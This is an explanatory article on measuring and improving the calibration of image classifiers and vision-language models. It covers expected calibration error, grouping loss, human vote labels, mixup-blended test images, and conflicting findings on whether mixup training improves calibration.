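# Synthetic images for exposing calibration failures in image classifiers and vision-language models

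## What calibration means and why ordinary test images can hide its failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck", and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are correct. When a calibrated classifier labels images with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on the probability as well as the label. A radiologist, for example, may look less carefully at a scan that the classifier has labeled with 90% confidence.

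Researchers normally check calibration on a test set of photographs, each with a single correct label. Such a test measures how often a model is right on average, but gives very little information about how unsure the model should be about a particular picture. For example, a blurred shape that half of people would call a cat and half a dog is still labeled "cat". Some researchers have therefore started to make ambiguous images by blending two classes or hiding part of the evidence, so that they know or control how much doubt is appropriate.

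### From raw scores to a confidence

A neural network does not compute probabilities directly. For each image it computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

If the scores for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. The arithmetic alone does not make 0.67 meaningful, because an untrained network also produces positive numbers that sum to one.

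Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work on neural networks uses. Of all the images that receive a confidence of $p$, a share $p$ must be classified correctly, whatever the value of $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1$$

This condition concerns only the top class. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, wanted the whole list of probabilities to match reality. In their self-driving car example, two classifiers both assign 0.9 to "no creature" in the road, but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". A top-class test can't distinguish them, though a car might need to behave differently in the two cases. Ignoring lower-ranked classes does more damage as images get more ambiguous,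 because the second choice is then correct more often. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) confirmed this by adding noise to the labels.

### The standard measurements

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ test predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, with $B_m$ the set of predictions in group $m$, and compares the accuracy of each group with its average confidence:

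$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 test images. On 60 of them the model has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.65 and its accuracy 0.60, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. (The formula appears with $1/M$ in place of $1/N$ in a paper on semantic mixing, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond One-Hot Labels*. That is a slip. It would give 5.5 here, and a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.)

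A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both groups in the example fall below it, which means the model is overconfident.

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 were overconfident. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while a five-layer network of an older design had 4.85%. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. They chose $T$ so that the probabilities fit a held-out set of labelled images as well as possible. With $T = 2$, the cat, dog and frog above get probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's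 ECE to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective correction for a model that has finished training.

ECE is easy to game because it does not reward a model for telling images apart. As Vaicenavicius and colleagues pointed out, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data and found that this constant predictor had the best average rank on an ECE-type measure, ahead of every model that used its input.

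Proper scoring rules close that loophole by giving each prediction a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model outputs the true probabilities. The two common ones are the log-loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class, and the Brier score, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Minimising log-loss is also the usual way to fit $T$.

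AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where "positive" might mean a correct answer or an ambiguous image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty scores to detect text questions that lacked necessary information. With a small language model, one score reached an AUROC of 0.78 and another only 0.54. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 can have the same AUROC as one with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6.

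### A calibrated model that is wrong about every image

Suppose a test set contains two classes. Half of the images are clear, and anyone who knew the subject would be certain of their class. The other half are ambiguous, and 60% of images that look like them belong to one class and 40% to the other. A model always picks the likelier class and gives a confidence of 0.8.

The model is right on all the clear images and 60% of the ambiguous ones, or 80% overall. All its predictions fall in one group, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is zero. Its accuracy is the best any model could reach from these images. Yet its confidence is 0.2 too low on every clear image and 0.2 too high on every ambiguous one.

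One might hope that the other measurements would catch this. They do not, at least not without help. Compare a second test set in which every image is a true 80/20 case, so that a constant confidence of 0.8 is exactly right:

| The model that always gives 0.8 | Half clear, half 60/40 | Every image 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AUROC, correct against wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
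| Error in confidence on each image | 0.2 | 0 |

The labels in such a test set are one-hot, meaning each gives all its probability to a single class. Comparing predictions with these labels shows only whether the model was right on each image, and in both columns it was right 80% of the time. The columns differ in which images the model got wrong. In the left column, all the mistakes are on ambiguous images, but the labels don't identify those images.

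Comparison with a better model would expose the weaker one. On the mixed set, a model that gave 1.0 to the clear images and 0.6 to the others would have a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.81. But this comparison requires already having the better model, and it does not show how far the best available model is from the truth.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, worked with an identity that makes the missing piece explicit. A model's expected score under a proper scoring rule is the sum of three terms:

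$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

ECE is meant to measure calibration loss. Grouping loss is the variation in true probabilities among images that receive the same confidence, and irreducible loss is what remains even for a model that outputs the true probabilities. In the table, the Brier score on the left consists of 0 calibration loss, 0.08 grouping loss and 0.24 irreducible loss, while the one on the right consists of 0, 0 and 0.32. With one label per image, an evaluator can measure the total and estimate calibration loss, but cannot directly separate grouping loss from irreducible loss.

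Temperature scaling does not help either. It would leave the model in this example unchanged, because 0.8 is already the single confidence value that best fits the labels. Any correction based only on confidence gives two images with the same confidence the same corrected value.

Ordinary labels are enough to detect some of the hidden error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divided images with similar confidence into regions, using the network's internal features, and checked whether accuracy differed between the regions. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. They applied the method to 15 vision models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found substantial grouping loss in most of the models on a variant of ImageNet made up of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and it persisted after recalibration. They found little or none on the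 ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. This is fairly encouraging for standard test conditions, but a lower bound near zero does not rule out grouping loss, because the method misses differences in accuracy within a region.

### Votes in place of single labels

One approach is to ask many people to label each image and keep the full count of votes as a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, and published them as CIFAR-10H. The votes revealed images that a network classified correctly but with too much confidence, too little confidence or the wrong probabilities for the other classes.

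Researchers commonly reduce such votes to the majority choice, which can make ECE favor overconfident models. If every label in the mixed test set is the likelier class, the model with a constant 0.8 and the model with the true probabilities are both right every time. The first has an ECE of 0.2. The second has no gap on the clear half and a gap of 0.4 on the ambiguous half, so its ECE is also 0.2. A model that is 100% confident in the likelier class for every image has an ECE of zero, even though it is overconfident on the ambiguous half.

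The same effect appears in real data. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a text task in which 100 people had judged, for each pair of sentences, whether one follows from the other. An artificial classifier that output exactly the human vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than a trained language model's 0.14. Temperature scaling cut the trained model's ECE to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues concluded that calibration should be defined for each item, with the model's probability for a class equal to the share of people who would choose that class.

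Correcting a model against majority labels can worsen its calibration. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial problem with three clusters of points, the middle one split 70/30 between two classes. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but it raised the ECE against labels drawn at the true 70/30 rate from 6.26% to 9.64% because it made the model more confident. On CIFAR-10H, one network had an ECE of 4.29% against labels drawn from the human votes when the temperature was fitted to majority labels, and 1.51% when it was fitted to the vote shares.

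How much this matters for ordinary photographs depends on the metric. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, also compared the two ways of fitting on CIFAR-10H and found a difference in Brier score of just 0.002 to 0.003, against an average of 0.079 on language tasks. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' result, since the Brier score in their experiment changed by a similarly small amount, from 0.112 to 0.110. Part of the explanation is probably that most CIFAR-10 images are not ambiguous, so a failure confined to the ambiguous ones barely changes the average over all images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) put more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images below 0.1 on its scale of label uncertainty.

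Tao and colleagues fitted a good temperature using one randomly chosen vote per image instead of all 51. This gave 1.53%, practically the same as the full count. Single labels are enough to set one number for a whole data set, provided they are an unbiased draw and not a majority verdict. Judging the confidence on one image takes more than a single label, because it requires knowing the probabilities for that image. Even 51 votes estimate a true 60% only to within about 7 percentage points (one standard error).

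Luo and colleagues called collecting real images with known uncertainty infeasible. CIFAR-10H suggests that this is too strong, but its half a million judgments cover only tiny photographs, most of them unambiguous. Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images partly because people make so few errors on sharp ones that a small number of votes provides little information.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

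A confidence of 0.6 can be appropriate for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be at 50/50 on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while no study of the coin would settle the toss in advance.

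Aleatoric uncertainty, like that of a coin toss, is the part that no better model could remove given the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes. More training data should shrink it, though *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against defining it as reducible. A true 60/40 image carries aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training data leads to epistemic uncertainty, which ideally disappears with more training.

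The words "given the same input" are important for images because doubt that is irreducible for one input can vanish with a richer one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, if the lower half of a photograph is covered, nobody can do better than guess what is under the cover, but removing it may settle the question.

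### Models that take images and text

The definitions so far assume a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text, fit them to varying degrees.

Contrastive VLMs such as CLIP score how well an image and a text match. One network converts the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training pushes matching pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarity scores into class probabilities. ECE and temperature scaling can therefore be applied without modification.

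Generative VLMs answer in words, and many of them contain a contrastive image encoder. *FUSE* (2026), a method for measuring uncertainty in such systems, treats the encoder and the text generator as separate sources of uncertainty. A free-form answer has no single number that serves as its confidence, and researchers estimate its uncertainty in four ways.

Researchers can use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, which works best when the answer is one letter from a multiple-choice list. They can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. Semantic entropy does this by comparing meanings, so "a dog" and "it's a dog" count as agreement. They can ask the model to state its confidence in its written answer, which is called verbalised confidence. Or they can let the model abstain, meaning decline to answer because the evidence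 is insufficient, and count how often it does so.

These readings can disagree. For example, a model might write "90% sure" under an answer that it gives in only six out of ten samples. Abstention is a decision, not a probability, so judging it requires comparing how often the model abstains when the evidence is adequate and when it is not. With ordinary photographs, a disagreement between the readings does not show which is closer to the right level of doubt.

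### Building the doubt into the image

Blending images supplies a target probability. Mixup, the simplest form, averages the pixels of two images in a chosen ratio and averages their labels in the same ratio, so an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog is labeled 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. An evaluator can then compare the model's confidence with a target probability for that individual image, which a one-hot test set cannot provide.

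Calibration measured on synthetic images is only as reliable as the assumption that each image looks like what it was generated to show. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people re-label a sample of synthetic digits, each generated as a cross between two digits and labelled by an existing classifier. For about a third of the sample, the human majority chose a different digit from the original label.

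One test is to cover part of an image, often filling the gap with generated content that suits the rest, and check whether the model becomes less confident. Vashurin and colleagues treat a masked image as an incomplete description of the full one. In their framework, revealing the hidden part cannot raise the expected loss of the best possible prediction. An ideal observer should therefore be no more confident, on average, with less of the picture, although covering a misleading detail can make a particular image easier. The test doesn't establish how much confidence should drop unless one can work out what the hidden region might have contained.

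## Blended images as a test with a known answer

To write mixup as a formula, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the pixel values of the two photographs and $y_1$ and $y_2$ their one-hot labels. With a mixing ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blended image and its label are

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first photograph and 100 in the second becomes 160. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method, used such blends to train classifiers, but the blends can also be used to test a trained classifier.

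The two formulas don't have to use the same $\lambda$. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) writes them with separate ratios for pixels and labels, to check whether those ratios should be equal.

### Running the test

An evaluator picks two photographs that the classifier labels correctly, blends their pixels with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and compares the classifier's probabilities for the blend with those weights. If a 60/40 blend of a cat and a dog gets 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, the confidence in cat is 0.35 too high.

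The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of probabilities with the target:

$$\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log\frac{\tilde{y}_k}{p_k} = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.95} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.05} \approx 0.56$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is the part of the log-loss that a better model could avoid, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench*, a set of text tasks with exactly known probabilities. If the blend's label is "cat" 60% of the time, the classifier's expected log-loss is 1.23. A model that gave exactly 0.6 would still have an expected log-loss of 0.67, and the difference is the divergence of 0.56.

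A one-hot "cat" label would reverse the ranking, because the classifier's log-loss would be only 0.05, while the model that gave 0.6 would have a log-loss of 0.51.

### Why 0.6 can be the right confidence

Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 blends with $\lambda = 0.6$ and randomly labels each one "cat" with probability 0.6 or "dog" with probability 0.4. A classifier that answers "cat" every time will be right on about 600 of them, so it is calibrated only if its confidence is 0.6. The expected log-loss for a confidence of $q$ in "cat" is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is also lowest at $q = 0.6$.

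This argument assumes that $\lambda$ can be determined from the pixels, which are all the classifier sees. If $\lambda$ varied evenly between 0 and 1 and a blend gave no clue to its value, the best probability for either class would be 0.5. In general, the best answer is the average of $\lambda$ over all blends that look the same.

The argument also assumes that the labels follow the rule. If a classifier is trained on blends with labels drawn at random according to that rule, 0.6 is the actual probability of the label in its data. Ordinary photographs include no such blends, so training on them doesn't make 0.6 the correct response to one. The target is then a convention, and whether it is a good one depends on what the blend looks like.

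### Mix-MNIST and Mix-CIFAR-10

In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021) built two data sets in which the labels do follow the rule. They were interested in medical images on which experts disagree, and wanted test cases with known probabilities. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. In each, they blended a random half of the images in pairs and left the rest unchanged. Each pair made one blend, so about a third of the final images were blends. For each pair, they picked $\lambda$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and used it both to mix the pixels and to draw the labels. Training images got one label each, and validation images got two or five.

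The extra labels make it possible to separate avoidable error from irreducible error. Write $\hat\mu_{ik}$ for the share of image $i$'s $n_i$ labels that name class $k$, and $p_{ik}$ for the model's probability. Mimori and colleagues estimated the avoidable squared error over $N$ images as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k\left[(\hat\mu_{ik}-p_{ik})^2 - \frac{\hat\mu_{ik}(1-\hat\mu_{ik})}{n_i-1}\right]$$

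The first term is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the label shares. The second subtracts the part of that distance caused by having so few labels. For example, a model may correctly give "cat" a probability of 0.6 on a 60/40 image with two labels. The label share for "cat" can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, never 0.6, so the first term averages 0.12 for that class. The second term also averages 0.12, so the estimate averages zero, as it should. With one label, the formula would divide by zero.

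These are the results for Mix-CIFAR-10 with two labels per validation image. The calibration errors are root-mean-square gaps, not the average absolute gap that ECE uses.

| Network | Avoidable squared error | Calibration error, class probabilities | Calibration error, predicted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.254 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.331 |
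| With α-calibration | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.021 |

The original network's total squared error was 0.352, which leaves 0.102 as irreducible. This is close to the 0.10 implied by how the images were constructed. A third of the images are blends, and random pairing would put two different classes in nine tenths of them. A blend of two different classes has an irreducible error of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which averages one third, so the expected total is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.10$.

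The calibration loss was 0.012 (0.109 squared), only about 5% of the avoidable error of 0.250. The rest is essentially grouping loss, which arises when images with different true probabilities receive the same prediction. Much of it probably comes from misclassified unblended photographs, as the network's accuracy was only 80%. Temperature scaling therefore improved calibration substantially but barely reduced the distance from the true probabilities.

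The last column concerns how often two labels for the same image differ. If the class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, two independent labels differ with probability $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$. But a network may also give 0.6 to a clear photograph that it has trouble recognising. People would all give that photograph the same label, so 0.48 is far too high. Temperature scaling made this worse because lowering the network's overconfident probabilities raised its predictions of disagreement, which were already too high.

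α-calibration, the correction that Mimori and colleagues proposed, adds a second output $\alpha_0$ for each image and multiplies the predicted disagreement by $\alpha_0/(\alpha_0+1)$. A large $\alpha_0$ means that the doubt lies in the image, and a small one means that the network is unsure about something on which labels would agree. With $\alpha_0 = 0.1$, the 0.48 falls to 0.04. The class probabilities stay the same. In the terms used earlier, the extra output separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and two labels per validation image were nearly enough to learn it: five labels lowered the error only from 0.036 to 0.032.

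The pattern also appeared in real images. On photographs of blood cells, labelled by an average of five or six technologists each, temperature scaling raised the error in predicted disagreement from 0.063 to 0.066. Adding α-calibration reduced it to 0.026.

### What people see in a blend

A 50/50 blend often doesn't look about equally like both of its classes, so $\lambda$ may be the wrong target for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) showed people 50/50 blends of ImageNet photographs for a tenth of a second and asked them to type what they saw. People named only one of the two images in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%.

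They also ran the blends through VGG19, an image classifier of the time, and counted an original as recognised if one of its top five classes was also among the blend's top five. VGG19 recognised only one of the two originals in 76.5% of cases. When people and VGG19 each recognised only one, it was the same one 79% of the time. The strength of the edges in each photograph was the best single predictor of which one was recognised, and was right 74% of the time for people and 77% for VGG19. Two photographs given equal weight in the blending formula can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they are perceived. However, people might have recognised the second image if they had looked for longer.

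Collins and colleagues blended pairs of CIFAR-10 test images and recruited 159 participants for three experiments with no time limit. In the first, 70 people looked at blends of one pair at a time, in steps of 0.1, and chose the one they thought others would most likely call a 50/50 mixture. On average, their choices were close to the true midpoint. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the perceived midpoint was off by 0.15 or more in at least one version of the experiment.

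In the second experiment, 81 people saw 2,070 blends, were told which two classes each contained, and estimated the mixing ratio. Plotted against the actual ratio, the median estimate followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This fits earlier research on categorical perception, which found that people's judgements change most sharply near the boundary between two categories. Estimates for individual blends could be much further from the actual ratio. People judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and a 50/50 blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. These figures average very few people's estimates, because the design guaranteed only two participants per image. Participants' average reported confidence also fell from 0.79 when one image had 90% of the weight to 0.63 at 50/50.

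The third experiment dropped the assumption that a blend must look like one of its source images. Eight people labelled 100 blends, choosing from all ten classes, and placed 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. Part of that figure may come from the procedure, which gave a small share to every class a participant had not ruled out. The exact number is also uncertain because the sample was small and the pictures were tiny and blurry. Even so, a classifier that gives these other classes some probability may be responding sensibly to the picture, although a mixup label gives them zero.

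Such discrepancies do not cancel out for confidence over many blends, even though people's midpoints were right on average, because confidence is always the larger of the two probabilities. Suppose people see half of a set of 50/50 blends as 90% the first class, and the other half as 90% the second. Their average for the first class is 0.5, which agrees with $\lambda$. But a classifier that matched them on every image would have a confidence of 0.9 throughout, and would score as overconfident by 0.4 on the blend test.

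Estimating the mixing ratio is also different from being unsure about the class. A person can see that a picture shows a cat laid over a dog and estimate the mixture at 60/40 without doubting that both animals are there. A softmax classifier can't express certainty that both are present, because its probabilities must sum to one. Blending with diffusion models is meant to avoid this problem by generating a single object with features of both classes.

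Collins and colleagues also trained networks on people's estimates in place of $\lambda$. In two comparisons, this did not lower the log-loss against the CIFAR-10H votes on ordinary images. In the first, they fitted a curve to the estimates for each pair of classes and used it to label new blends throughout training. The log-loss was practically the same, 1.16 with these labels and 1.15 with $\lambda$. In the second, they added the 2,070 blends to a set of ordinary photographs and varied only the labels of the blends. The log-loss was 1.65 with $\lambda$ and 1.78 with the human estimates. It fell to 1.48 when they also softened each label according to how unsure people had been, so the reported doubt seems to have been more useful than the corrected ratio.

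### Votes as the target

CIFAR-10H labels unaltered photographs with human votes, so there is no overlay to interpret. Peterson and colleagues doubted that mixup's labels could replace such votes, because mixup's formula treats all pairs of classes alike. A 60/40 blend of a cat and a dog gets the same weights as one of a cat and a truck, though people confuse cats with dogs far more often. They fine-tuned networks on either mixup labels or human votes, then tested them against held-out votes. The networks fine-tuned on votes had lower log-loss, by a small margin for DenseNet (0.32 against 0.36) and a large one for PyramidNet (0.28 against 0.49).

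Votes also pick out images that are hard for machines. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* found that as classifiers become more accurate, their remaining mistakes fall increasingly on images with uncertain human labels. And the range of doubt in a single class can be wide. Among images that CIFAR-10 labels "cat", the share of voters who agreed runs from 4% to 100%, as Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Is one annotation enough?*

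But vote shares are estimates, and Dai and colleagues note that they can depend on how the votes were collected. In CIFAR-10H each person had to choose one of ten labels, so someone torn between "cat" and "dog" cast the same vote as someone who was certain. Votes are also hard to extend to blends, because every pair of photographs and every value of $\lambda$ gives a new image to label.

### Shapes whose probabilities follow a rule

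Schmarje and colleagues also made a data set in which the probabilities are exact. Each image shows one coloured shape on a black background. There are six classes: circles and ellipses in red, green or blue. Pure red has a hue of 0, green 120 and blue 240, while a circle has an axis ratio of 1 and a clear ellipse has a ratio of 2. Values in between give intermediate probabilities. A shape with a hue of 60 is half red and half green, and an axis ratio of 1.3 makes it 70% circle and 30% ellipse. Multiplying the two gives 0.35 each for red circle and green circle, and 0.15 each for red ellipse and green ellipse. (The paper's own version of this example swaps the shares of circle and ellipse and lists blue in place of green. Both appear to be slips.)

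The set has 15,000 images, 9,000 of which have a random hue and axis ratio. The researchers drew about 100 labels for each image from its probabilities. On average, 74% of an image's labels agree with the majority, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H, so the set contains far more ambiguity.

This exposed a problem with methods that clean up noisy labels. A network trained on one randomly drawn label per image had a KL divergence of 0.08 from the label shares. Cleaning the labels first raised the divergence to 0.18 with ELR+ and 0.33 with DivideMix. A likely explanation is that these methods treated minority labels as mistakes, although here those labels correctly reflected the image.

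Hue and axis ratio, which determine the target, are visible in the picture, whereas $\lambda$ might be hidden in a blend. However, the rule is no closer to human perception, since most people would call a hue of 60 yellow. The shapes also cannot test an existing classifier of photographs, which was not trained to follow the rule. They are best suited to checking whether a training method or a calibration measure recovers probabilities that are known to be correct. Dai and colleagues apply the same idea to text. They simulate cases such as loan defaults, hide some of the facts that determine the outcome, and calculate the exact probability from what remains visible.

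### Majority labels and disagreement

The blend test also shows why majority labels spoil calibration, as Tao and colleagues found for temperature scaling. If each of the 1,000 blends with $\lambda = 0.6$ gets its more likely label instead of a random draw, all 1,000 labels are "cat". The expected log-loss becomes $-\log q$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1, so any correction fitted to these labels raises the confidence.

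In a mixed data set, wrong answers on other images work against this pressure by pushing confidence down. Tao and colleagues showed that the fitted temperature ends up too low if the model's confidence on the ambiguous images already exceeds the true probability. In their artificial problem, the fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 makes a model more confident. For one network on CIFAR-10H, it was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full vote shares. Both reduce confidence, but 2.03 does not reduce it enough.

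A more flexible correction does not help if it is fitted to the wrong target. In the artificial problem, temperature scaling and two other standard methods all left an error of about 9.7% against the true label rates. Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts every class score using all the others, did consistently worse than temperature scaling when fitted to majority labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted it to the full label distribution instead, it reduced ECE by 55% to 87% relative to temperature scaling across four benchmarks.

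They also tried a method for data sets that have only majority labels. It softens each label using the model's own confidence, and it reduced ECE by between 9% and 77%. Only two of the four benchmarks had real votes, one on images and one on text. The other two were collections of skin images, for which they simulated the disagreement from a model of how dermatologists confuse diagnoses.

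## Training on blended images: when calibration improves and when it worsens

In mixup's original use, researchers train a network on blended images and test it on unaltered photographs. Accuracy often rises by a point or more, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how mixup affects calibration. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strongly they mixed the images, how overconfident their networks were initially, and whether they applied temperature scaling before comparing calibration.

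### How soft labels lower confidence

When labels are one-hot, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its log-loss by pushing its raw scores further apart, which makes it more confident. Labelling a blend 60/40 counters this because the loss rises as confidence goes above 0.6. Blends also cover the space between training images. As the mixing weight λ goes from 1 to 0, the target shifts steadily from one class to the other, so the network learns to change its prediction gradually instead of jumping between two near-certain answers.

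During training, λ usually comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α sets the strength of mixing. At α = 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. At α = 0.1, most values are close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like ordinary photographs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, used an identity that shows how much this softens the labels. Let $y$ be the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight, $\bar\lambda$ the average of that larger weight, and $\bar y$ the average label in the training set. Averaged over random partners, the blend's label is

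$$\bar{y} + \bar\lambda\,(y - \bar{y})$$

With ten equally common classes and α = 1, $\bar\lambda$ is 0.75, so the main class gets 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 on average. With α = 0.1 it gets about 0.95. On average, mixup changes the labels in the same way as label smoothing, an older technique that moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others. Mixup also shrinks the pixels towards the average image in the same way, so a network can learn to be more confident about unblended photographs than these averages. If it doesn't learn this fully, it ends up underconfident.

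### The case for mixup

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration, in *On Mixup Training*. They trained networks on several collections of small images and on ImageNet, and found that mixup generally lowered the ECE. With ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the ECE fell from 2.3% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 (α = 0.4) and from 4.9% to 3.5% on CIFAR-100 (α = 0.5), and accuracy rose by about one point on both. With α = 1, however, the ECE rose to 10% and 9.1% because the networks became underconfident. The best values of α were between 0.2 and 0.4.

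They also tested whether the benefit came from the blended images or from the soft labels by giving each blend the one-hot label of the nearer class. Networks trained this way did not get the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the soft labels seemed essential. The benefit of full mixup also lasted, with ECE showing no upward trend even after 1,000 passes through the training data, five times the usual number.

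Another experiment used images unlike anything in the training data. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then showed it ImageNet photographs from other classes and images of pure random noise. They measured how well its confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones:

| Method | AUROC, unfamiliar photographs | AUROC, random noise |
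|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mixup | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Temperature scaling can change these figures because, with more than two classes, it can alter which of two images gets the higher confidence. Its poor result here was not typical, though. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, a temperature-scaled network trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.82 for mixup. When they swapped the two data sets, mixup was slightly ahead, with 0.78 against 0.76. The large gain on random noise is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain on unfamiliar photographs.

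### Networks that got worse

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that mixup worsened calibration on four of five data sets. These are averages over several networks:

| Data set | ECE, ordinary training (%) | ECE, mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 4.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.90 | 5.00 |
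| Bird species | 2.39 | 14.22 |
| Car models | 2.06 | 18.13 |

Accuracy was not the problem. It rose on four of the data sets and fell by less than 0.1 points on the fifth.

They argued that mixup sets its labels without regard to the class proportions among real images, on which calibration depends. λ matches those proportions only if they change linearly from one image to another, which is not guaranteed. To explain why Thulasidasan and colleagues had found a benefit, they noted that their own networks were much deeper.

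The table also suggests a simpler explanation. Mixup helped on the one data set where ordinary training had left a large calibration error. On the other four, the networks had little overconfidence to remove, but mixup still lowered their confidence.

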